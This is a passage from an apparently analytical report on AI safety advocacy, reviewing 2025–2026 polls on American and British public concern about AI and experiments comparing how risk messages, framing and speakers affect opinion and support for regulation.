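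Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats OpenAI's and Anthropic's sides as one problem. It counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups before the midterms, and argues that such sums drown out ordinary voters whichever policy the money supports. This is a fair objection to Public First Action's claim to be "elevating the American public's call for AI safeguards", even if most of the public does want safeguards.

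The records support the accusation about donors better than the other accusations against the safety movement, but only in a limited form. A few rich people pay for much of the work, some of them invested in Anthropic, and one major political group conceals most of its election funding. The records don't show that those donors control what the groups say. The entrenchment charge is a reasonable suspicion about joint limits on the pace of AI, but it doesn't explain well why anyone would demand a pause. The marketing charge has the weakest evidence, because many of the warnings came from people with nothing to sell, some of whom expected to be worse off for speaking.

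## What surveys show about public concern and trust

AI safety campaigners cite polls as evidence that they speak for ordinary people. Most American polls from 2026 find that the public is worried about AI and wants stricter rules, but they also find that few Americans count AI among the issues that matter most to them.

### How worried people are

Several surveys together are a better guide than one because wording changes the answers. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five American surveys for the website Our World in Data. All five used random samples, reached either by dialling random telephone numbers or through panels recruited at random. Roser left out surveys that use opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because they can be badly wrong. One opt-in survey found that 20% of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth,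 but when Pew Research Center put the same question to a random sample, it found 3%.

The table below also draws on Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

| Pollster and dates in 2026 | Adults | Question | Negative | Positive |
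|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | 1,397 | Will AI do more harm or more good? | 55% | 34% |
| Gallup and Bentley University, 4–11 May | 3,270 | Does AI do more harm or more good? (middle answer offered) | Nearly 40% | 9% |
| Annenberg, 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | How will AI affect the United States over ten years? (middle answer offered) | 42% | 17% |
| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 | Does AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? (middle answer offered) | 52% | 9% |
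| Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% | 42% |

The positive share ranges from 9% to 42%, largely because many people choose a middle answer when a survey offers one. Negative views are more common than positive ones in every survey, so a campaign can safely say that more Americans dislike what AI is doing than like it. But Ipsos found people evenly divided on whether AI was good or bad for them personally. Many apparently find it useful and still think it harms society.

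Americans' views on AI are not typical of the world. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). American polls are therefore poor evidence that a campaign speaks for humanity, though they can support a claim to speak for Americans.

Questions about the speed of AI give steadier results. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had found that 63% said "too quickly", even though respondents could answer "not sure", and 16% did.

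In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. However, respondents could rate as many goals important as they liked. When YouGov asked 2,051 adults about AI between 16 and 18 September, most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most people in the same survey wanted to slow AI down and very few wanted to stop it completely. This fits a demand for safety standards or a slower pace better than a demand for prohibition, although a ban on superintelligence would still let people keep the AI they already use.

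### How many people expect extinction?

Estimates of how many Americans fear extinction from AI vary much more. In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" and 73% were somewhat or very concerned. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports another September poll that asked about the risk of AI destroying humanity. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll that asked 3,008 registered voters whether extinction was likely. The table also includes the survival question from David Shor's autumn polling and the Ipsos poll from October.

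| What people said | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Roser |
| AI very or somewhat likely to threaten humanity's survival | 64% | thezvi |
| At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% | Hashim and colleagues |
| A high risk of human extinction | 33% | The Pulse of NH |
| Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% | Jain |

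These figures are compatible, because people can be very concerned about an outcome they don't expect. A safety group that says most Americans worry about extinction and an opponent who says most Americans don't think it likely can both cite a real poll. In the Ipsos survey, a third of people saw a high risk of human extinction, which is still a large share of the country. Many more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%) or eliminating many jobs (65%).

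In 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism, found that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement on the risk of extinction from AI and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample to explain their answers. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that, among those who disagreed, 36% said other problems mattered more, 23% did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 22% said AI was not a threat yet.

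Many objectors were responding to the statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They might have supported action on AI without accepting that it belonged on the same list. The "not yet" objection is probably weaker now than in 2023 because AI has become much more capable, but the objection about priorities has held up better.

### How much it matters to them

In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction was likely, but only about 2% thought so and also put AI among their top two issues. Some of the other 25% may have answered without much thought, or may not see anything their vote could do about it.

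The Seismic Foundation found a similar gap in June 2025, when it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) reported that people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, even though only 31% were confident that it would benefit humanity. It also found that few people searched the internet for "AI extinction" even after the well-known open letters of 2023, and that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. Seismic wants campaigns to focus on such everyday harms and has tested messages about them, so these findings suit its strategy.

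AI has become more important to voters since then. Early in 2026, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a slide deck from Shor's polling firm, Blue Rose Research, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues. It also found that AI had risen more than any other issue over the past year. By autumn, AI ranked 22nd. The blogger who reprinted Shor's later figures linked the sudden jump in September to the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

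A rank is hard to interpret without knowing what else is on the list. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported from Blue Rose's polling that AI mattered more to voters than guns, climate change or abortion, which makes it sound like a much higher priority than 29th place does.

The format of the question makes a big difference too:

- In October, Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) found that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote. Pew asked about each issue separately, so people could call all of them very important, and AI came 11th of 16.
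- In July, a poll that Puck (2026) published asked voters to choose the country's biggest issue from a list. AI was the first choice of 2% and the first or second choice of 4%.
- Also in October, less than 0.5% named AI or data centres when a New York Times/Siena poll let voters name any issue, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that month put AI at 3% as the country's most important problem.

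The July and October figures come from different pollsters, so they can't be compared closely. But they suggest that the surge Shor measured in September mostly moved AI up within the middle of people's lists, still far from the top.

AI can matter politically even if few voters rank it as a top issue. Hashim and colleagues pointed out that gun safety and abortion have never been top-five issues for most voters, yet the minority who care intensely can swing elections. They also thought AI was adding to worries about corruption, jobs and electricity bills, an effect that a list of separate issues would miss. Voters seem to have firmer views when AI affects their own area. In the October survey by Pew Research Center, 61% disliked politicians who supported building data centres nearby, and 8% liked them.

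### An advocacy poll taken apart

The Future of Life Institute surveyed 1,004 likely voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026, shortly before it released *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. It asked them to choose between two visions of AI. In Statement A, AI serves people without replacing them, humans stay in charge, society prevents concentrated power, children and relationships are protected, privacy rights are strong, and companies are accountable for harm. In Statement B, AI develops quickly without heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works.

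According to the Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), 80% of respondents chose A and 10% chose B. The institute called this "a clear public mandate" for guardrails.

The result does show that voters prefer a general description of controlled AI to one of lightly regulated AI. The controlled version was chosen by 89% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris and 73% of people who had voted for Donald Trump. The margin of error was ±4.7 points, which is far too small for chance to explain the overall gap of 70 points. That margin is wide for a survey of 1,004 people, probably because the institute weighted the answers heavily.

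The pair of statements can't show which aim people were supporting. Suppose 30% of voters care only about protecting children, another 30% only about making companies liable, and another 20% only about keeping humans in charge. All of them would choose A, producing the same 80%, even though no aim had more than 30% support. The institute can't tell from these answers whether a voter who chose A to protect her children would support a limit on training large models.

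The choice also omitted the usual arguments for developing AI quickly. Statement B mentioned no new medicines, higher wages or lead over China, and Statement A mentioned no drawbacks. Few AI companies would accept B as a fair summary of what they want. An industry group could easily write the opposite pair, with cures and good jobs in one statement and bureaucrats and Chinese dominance in the other, and might also get a large majority.

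The institute did ask about many of the aims separately, which is more informative. For example, 83% agreed that operators must be able to shut down powerful systems promptly. Fewer people, 69%, supported the institute's most distinctive demand, a prohibition on superintelligence, while 9% opposed it and about 22% took neither side. This was the lowest agreement for any single statement in its write-up. That figure may still overstate support, because people tend to agree with statements on subjects they haven't thought about, and "superintelligence" is an unfamiliar word.

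Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported a better test, because the question included a reason to go faster and the pollster had less interest in the answer. In the December 2025 poll, 1,001 registered voters chose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development. This supports the general direction of the institute's finding, but it is weak evidence of what voters think about any particular law.

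### Where the public divides

British opinion looks similar except when the questions involve a benefit that people can easily picture. *UK Compass* reports a survey that Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights ran in December 2025, with an effective sample of 2,774 adults after weighting. In the survey, 85% supported stronger laws to make AI safe, while 10% preferred voluntary industry guidelines. Respondents also chose between safety and economic opportunity on six issues. They preferred the safer option by ratios of three to one up to seven to one on independent oversight, copyright, child safety and national control of technology. But they were almost evenly divided on digital identity and on letting technology companies use National Health Service data to improve care. The report's summary says that the public picks safety "every time", which is hard to reconcile with those two results.

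Some groups worry about AI more than others. In Britain, 13% of women and 25% of men were excited about AI, and women were ten percentage points more likely to be concerned. Blue Rose Research found a smaller gap in the same direction in the United States. In Seismic's five countries, women and people with lower incomes were more worried than average. The crowds at AI safety protests are mostly male, so they differ from the people who worry most about AI. In Britain, however, people from ethnic minorities were more likely to be excited about AI than white British people (30% compared with 17%).

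The gap between Democrats and Republicans on AI may be growing. In late May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said it was advancing "too fast". Trump called fear of AI a hoax between the two polls. The pollsters used different methods, so some of the change may not be real, and CBS News still found in mid-September that views didn't closely follow party.

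The Ipsos poll found that 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. Regulation had wider support. In Annenberg's summer survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Campaigners can still say that both parties' voters want more rules, but the claim will become harder to defend if Republicans continue to follow Trump.

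### Researchers and the public

Safety campaigns often rely on scientists to show that the danger is real. But most AI researchers think first of other worries, according to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2024, the team surveyed 4,260 researchers who had published AI papers, and compared some of their answers with British public surveys from 2023.

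Researchers and the public chose the same top three harms from a list: disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. They disagreed much more about the benefits. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI could have no positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

When researchers named their greatest worry, 3% chose existential risk and another 4% chose alignment and control (keeping AI in line with human aims). Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%. O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% figure as a corrective to the attention that existential risk receives. The figure is evidence against the idea that most AI researchers see extinction as the main problem. It doesn't show how many think extinction is possible, because someone who considers it a serious risk may worry more about something else. The survey is also old for AI research,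 and fewer than one in twelve of those invited completed it.

### Whom people trust

Surveys show little public trust in companies' use of AI or in the industry's leaders. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. CNBC and Generation Lab asked 1,088 people about nine leading figures in the industry, and a majority distrusted each one. *ИИ не завоевал доверия людей, а его создатели — тем более* (2026), a Russian-language report on the poll from bb.lv, put distrust lowest for Microsoft's Satya Nadella, at 65%. About 75% distrusted Anthropic's Dario Amodei, despite his company's emphasis on safety.

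Yet in a September poll that Hashim and colleagues cited, 60% of voters thought AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers". In a March survey by Blue Rose Research, 67% distrusted statements by government and technology leaders that AI would not cause widespread job losses. People may find a warning more believable than a promise from someone who profits from the product. They may therefore believe an executive's warning about AI without trusting the executive to manage the danger.

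Trust in government is little higher. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported in January 2026 that 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a view that had changed little since 2023. In Britain, 80% distrusted their government's ability to control AI. Many people evidently want laws but doubt that the government can write or enforce them.

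Americans also disagree about who else should oversee AI. In the December Fox News poll, 28% of voters chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In Annenberg's survey, a bare majority of 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead over the states, which offers little support to either side of the dispute over preemption. Only 36% in the CNBC poll thought an independent body of experts should set the rules.

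Neither party has won the public's confidence on AI. Republicans had a small edge on handling the issue in a September poll (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). In the later AP-NORC poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to deal with it. A campaign that relies on politicians from one party will reach many people who already doubt those politicians.

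## Experiments that compare messages

Polls show what people already worry about. A campaign also has to choose which dangers to talk about, and experiments can show what difference that choice makes. Many of these experiments concern extinction risk, partly because critics say that talking about it distracts from present harms.

### Do warnings about extinction crowd out present harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested that criticism with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

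Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants at random to four groups. Three groups read five news headlines, each with the opening lines of its story. One set of headlines covered AI as a catastrophic threat, another covered present harms such as biased decisions and misinformation, and the third covered AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would not differ in style. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

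The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how the catastrophic headlines affected those ratings. Its last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested. Researchers usually want this figure to be below 0.05.

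| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

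Six of the seven changes are increases. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance and is the study's best evidence for distraction. But the same rating did not fall in the third experiment, which had more participants.

People in every group, including those who had just read about catastrophe, thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Yet they rated the impact of both about equally, which is odd if they took the existential outcomes literally, because human extinction would be far worse than a biased hiring system. They may not have pictured extinction, or they may have rated both harms so high that the scale left little room to show a difference.

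Gilardi concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate shouldn't treat the two kinds of risk as alternatives. The experiments support him on readers' concern, but they didn't measure how officials and donors divide their time and money, which was the subject of Merve Hickok's complaint.

### Ranking eighteen messages

Trippenbach and colleagues designed their message test to make people choose. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations (a European think tank) and the campaign agency Blue State. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they had 1,063 Americans compare 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

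The test used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, picked at random, and the respondent chose the most compelling and the least compelling. This avoids a common problem with ratings, where people can give everything a high score. Each person answered 15 questions, so each message appeared about 3.3 times per person (15 × 4 ÷ 18) and about 3,540 times in the whole sample.

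The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people chose it as worst from the number of times they chose it as best, and divide by the number of times it appeared:

score = (best − worst) ÷ times shown

As an invented example, suppose a message about jobs appeared 3,540 times, and people chose it as best 1,240 times and as worst 530 times. Its score is (1,240 − 530) ÷ 3,540, or about +0.20. If an extinction message appeared equally often and people chose it as best 620 times and as worst 1,150 times, its score is about −0.15. Every question produces one best and one worst, so the scores of all 18 messages average about zero, however good or bad the messages are. A score of −0.15 therefore means that people found the message less compelling than the others on the list, not that it put them off.

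In the real test, messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Messages about everyday harms did not always appeal more than messages about severe risks. Weapons of mass destruction got a modest score, while people tended to choose inequality and mental health, which are much closer to daily life, as least compelling, along with existential risk. Weapons may have scored higher because people can easily picture them. Trippenbach and colleagues thought that global security worries at the time had probably raised the weapons score.

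A theme's score also depends on how its three messages were worded. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," scored badly enough to pull down the whole theme, while the other two averaged about zero. A reader who saw only the theme's score might conclude that Americans don't care about mental health. Poor wording could also have lowered the score for extinction. Scores for the messages about children varied least, so that theme's result is less likely to depend on one good message.

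Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction messages fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and pay less attention to dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. The first explanation also fits poorly with the Zurich experiments, in which people who read about catastrophe became more concerned about it.

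The ranking, like Seismic's survey findings, suits the foundation's strategy of starting with everyday harms. Hoes and Gilardi, who work at a university, had no comparable stake, but they also found that people were more concerned about present harms.

### Appeal, persuasion and mobilisation

Choosing a message from a list doesn't show that someone would act on it, though Trippenbach and colleagues describe their result as showing which themes can mobilise people. A message can succeed in three ways that researchers have to measure separately. Appeal is how compelling people find a message, usually compared with other messages. Persuasion is how much the message changes people's beliefs or opinions, measured against similar people who didn't receive it. Mobilisation is whether the message leads people to do something, such as signing a petition, calling a legislator or joining a group.

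The same message can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose a campaign tests a message about jobs and a message about extinction on 1,000 voters each. The jobs message is compelling to 600 voters, but nearly all of them already favoured regulation, and only 10 change their minds. The extinction message is compelling to only 150, but 60 change their minds. The jobs message therefore has more appeal, while the extinction message is more persuasive. If the jobs message then prompts 40 existing supporters to call Congress and none of the 60 converts does anything, the jobs message also mobilises more people.

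The Seismic test and the Zurich experiments used different comparisons, so their results don't contradict each other. In the Seismic test, people found extinction messages less compelling than messages about jobs. In the Zurich experiments, extinction headlines raised concern about catastrophe compared with no headlines at all.

A message's appeal may be a particularly poor predictor of whether people will act on it when the message is about jobs. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about employment but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Someone with that view might consistently choose the jobs message but never call a legislator about AI.

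Hardly anyone has measured mobilisation directly. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants about a petition for responsible AI development, but their article concentrates on ratings of risk. In a proposal on the grant-funding website Manifund, the British research group Social Change Lab wrote that "virtually no empirical research exists on how to mobilize around AI governance". The group proposed to test messages about lost jobs, AI in warfare, surveillance and extinction, and to record actions such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group.

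Such experiments need many participants because few people will act after reading one message. The proposal budgeted for about 1,600 participants and eight conditions, which leaves at most 200 people in each. Suppose 10 of the 200 people who read no message sign a petition. At least 21 of the 200 people who read a given message would have to sign for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual standard. A real increase from 5% to 7% would be valuable to a campaign, but an experiment of this size would probably miss it.

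### What a longer text can do

Most persuasion experiments compare readers of a text with people who read little or nothing. In May 2024 researchers gave some Americans a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits and gave others an article of similar length on its risks. A control group read only a short definition of AI. Both articles covered subjects such as health care, education and public safety. On education, for example, the positive article promised teaching tailored to each student, while the negative one warned that students might not learn to write. The 3,165 respondents answered on seven-point scales.

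The negative article lowered people's view of AI's effects on jobs, health, safety, education and quality of life by 0.80 points compared with the control group, while the positive article raised it by 0.40. The negative article also lowered support for developing AI further by 0.67 points, and the positive article raised it by 0.24. The effect on regulation was smaller. The negative article raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points, and the positive article did not reduce it.

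These comparisons are flawed because the researchers ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but couldn't screen the control group this way because it had no article to read. The analysis included 1,330 people in the control group but only 829 who had read the positive article and 877 who had read the negative one. If the screening removed impatient people only from the article groups, and impatient people think differently about AI, part of the apparent effect comes from that difference between the groups. The comparison between the two article groups is more reliable because both went through the same screening. Their views of AI's effects differed by 1.2 points, which is a large difference for a single article.

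The negative article also made people slightly more inclined to think that science creates new problems as it solves old ones. The question was about science, not scientists, but a campaign that relies on professors to deliver its warnings might want to know whether those warnings also reduce trust in professors.

An earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021), found much smaller effects. It used single sentences and pictures instead of articles. The negative sentence said that AI would disrupt lives and could end humanity. Of the people who read it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 59% of those who read a positive sentence and 58% of those who read neither. The length of the text is an obvious explanation for the difference in effects, but there are other possible ones. The later article was about everyday life, and its readers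 had lived with ChatGPT for more than a year.

Tone may matter as well. In another experiment, 1,200 Americans received fearful, hopeful or mixed messages about existential and catastrophic risk, while a control group received none. The fearful messages increased people's sense of the risk the most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. The hopeful messages increased support for regulation the most, partly because they made people think that regulation could work. This fits what Benford saw among nuclear disarmament activists, and it supports PauseAI's advice to follow a warning with a reason for hope. It also suggests that a campaign should choose its tone according to whether it wants a pause or regulation.

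These experiments used different texts, but in each of them, reading about AI's risks made people somewhat more favourable to regulation. An experiment on AI's environmental effects had the same result. In all of these experiments, however, people read only one side of the case.

### An evening at Harvard

An hour of argument in person exposes people to a message more intensively than an article does. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard University on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, spoke for about 13 minutes. He then discussed the subject for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised objections. Soares also took questions from the audience.

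*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys from the start and end of an evening event, with before-and-after answers matched for 89 people. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 40–60% before the event to 60–80% afterwards. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

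The change in the median makes the effect look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from one range to the next. The average estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people in the audience, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

People who said they had previously heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine of these 15 people raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. It makes sense that an argument has more effect on people who haven't heard it, but the groups are so small that the pattern among experts could easily be chance.

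This study is much weaker evidence than the experiments because it had no control group. People who have just listened to a speaker may feel they ought to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and some may have left because they weren't convinced. Kestin and Soares both took part in the event, and Soares was trying to persuade the audience. They acknowledge most of these problems, and also that people who choose to attend an event with such a title are unusual.

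The evening does show that a message few people would pick from a list can hold an audience's attention for an hour and change some minds. Trippenbach and colleagues tested extinction against other subjects on the general public, while Soares was speaking to people who had already chosen that subject. A campaign that wants committed volunteers may care more about audiences like Soares's, but it will win few elections by appealing to them.

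### Wording and policy design

Some critics object to descriptions of AI that make machines sound human. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such language changes readers' views of AI. Between January and May 2026, Americans recruited through Prolific answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Hou and colleagues excluded those who did badly on a reading test, which left 815 participants.

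In one experiment, four groups read neutral explanations of either language models or recommendation systems, with or without wording that made the systems sound human. For example, the human-sounding version said that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little difference to people's views on losing control of AI, replacing workers, safety testing or AI's overall effect on society. The study can't rule out a small effect, or one that builds up over years of reading.

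A fifth group of 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet about catastrophic risks and major harms, and came to see AI's effect on society much less favourably. Hou and colleagues calculated that the data were about 147,000 times more likely if views had changed than if they hadn't. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, is very strong evidence that views changed, but it doesn't measure how much they changed. Surprisingly, the results were inconclusive on whether the packet made people more worried about losing control of AI.

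The Doomsday readers also became less confident that testing can make AI safe. If this effect is real, groups that describe a catastrophe and then ask for compulsory tests weaken their own case for the tests. But Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, in a fixed order, which could explain some of the change. Their suggestion that a text's substance matters more than its style is a reasonable reading of the results.

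In a German experiment with 862 people, machine-like wording made readers trust AI more, which seems to conflict with Hou and colleagues' findings. Hou and colleagues did not ask about trust, so the two studies may have measured different things. However, they cite earlier work in which human-like wording made no difference to trust, and that result may really conflict with the German one.

Naming a rival country can change answers too. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) used the British survey from December 2025 to ask how important it was for the United Kingdom to develop its own AI. One group read only that question, another also read "rather than relying on technologies from the United States", and a third read "before China does". Overall, people thought it more important when the question mentioned the United States, while mentioning China divided them. Stone reports that in a parallel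 American study, mentioning China raised support for domestic AI investment among working-class populists but put off free-market business voters. AI companies that argue against regulation by pointing to China may therefore lose some of their natural supporters, although neither survey question was about regulation.

Conjoint experiments test the contents of a policy by asking people to choose between proposals whose features vary at random, which lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects the chance that people choose a proposal. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, surveyed in December 2025. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, put either government or technology companies in charge, and worked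 either nationally or internationally.

Safety had the largest effect on people's choices. They chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44%, a difference of 12 percentage points. The preferences for government over companies and for international over national rules were about a quarter as strong. Political ideology made no difference to any of these preferences, but people with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs preferred safety less strongly than everyone else. The public may therefore be easier to win over to safety rules than the elites that safety groups approached first.

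A lead of 56% to 44% is much smaller than the one in the December Fox News poll, in which eight in ten American voters preferred careful development. Part of the gap arises because, when features vary at random, both proposals in a pair have the same aim about half the time, and the aim can't affect the choice. In the other half, safety must have won about 62% of the time to produce an average of 56%. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences between countries and from the other features, which gave people reasons to choose a proposal whose aim they liked less. Real bills also combine popular and unpopular parts, so the 56% figure may be a better guide to how much the word "safety" helps.

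Lundgren and Tallberg asked about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. People who chose safety may have been thinking of surveillance or autonomous weapons, so the results can't show whether they would support limits on superintelligence. American respondents had no clear preference between national and international rules, which offers little encouragement to campaigns for a treaty.

### The missing comparison

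No published experiment appears to have directly compared presenting AI safety as a public concern with presenting it as a narrow interest. The closest studies tested only one of these approaches or covered a different subject.

The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that advises advocates on communication, tested public-interest language about biased AI for *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). It recommends appealing to justice and saying that AI should benefit everyone. Its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. Some participants read a short message, and a control group read none. The appeal to justice helped people see that biased AI can harm low-income communities and communities of colour.

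That result shows that the appeal did better than no message, but not that it did better than an appeal on behalf of one group. Many of the recommended messages also combine the two kinds of appeal, calling for AI that benefits everyone and then naming the communities that suffer most. The first experiment took place before ChatGPT existed, and none of the three experiments was about severe risks.

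FrameWorks wants people to worry less about those risks. It recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and adding that AI isn't conscious. In focus groups and interviews, this explanation seemed to reassure people who had feared an AI takeover. FrameWorks counts that as correcting a misconception, whereas PauseAI would count it as a failure. The finding is compatible with the small effects of wording that Hou and colleagues found, because telling people that AI isn't conscious adds a claim as well as changing the style.

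The British survey addressed more directly whose interest a policy serves. Stone found that even most voters for the right-wing party Reform UK preferred a frame about reining in billionaire technology owners to a pro-business one. Stone calls the billionaire frame the only one tested that appealed to both Reform and Green voters. This is evidence that accusing opponents of serving a narrow interest helps. But the two frames also differed in their stance on business and regulation, so the survey can't isolate the effect of the accusation.

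Stone also tested five policy messages by having people rate their persuasiveness from 0 to 100 as they went along. The best ones named who was responsible, what was at stake and what to do about it, much like the clear frames of the homeless campaigns that Cress and Snow studied. Hopeful messages without a named actor or a plan did well at first but lost support when people reflected on them. The lack of a plan may explain why these British messages did worse than those in the experiment where hope raised support for regulation, partly by convincing people that regulation would be effective. Stone's ratings measure appeal, and with only five messages it is hard to tell which ingredient made the difference. Philanthropic donors funded the work, and Stone says they had no influence on its findings.

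A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could describe one law, such as compulsory safety reports from the largest developers, in the same words to everyone. They could then tell one group that it protects the whole public, another that it protects the jobs of a particular profession, and a third nothing about who benefits. Half of each group could also read an opponent's claim that the law serves a few donors or established companies. The researchers could ask participants whether they support the law, offer everyone a chance to write to a legislator, and count how many do.

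## Experiments and events that test the messenger

Many AI safety campaigners believe that the right speaker can win over people who would ignore the same argument from someone else, so they recruit pastors, former engineers and YouTube presenters. Psychologists have studied this idea since the mid-twentieth century, but hardly anyone has tested it on warnings about advanced AI.

### Why the speaker might matter

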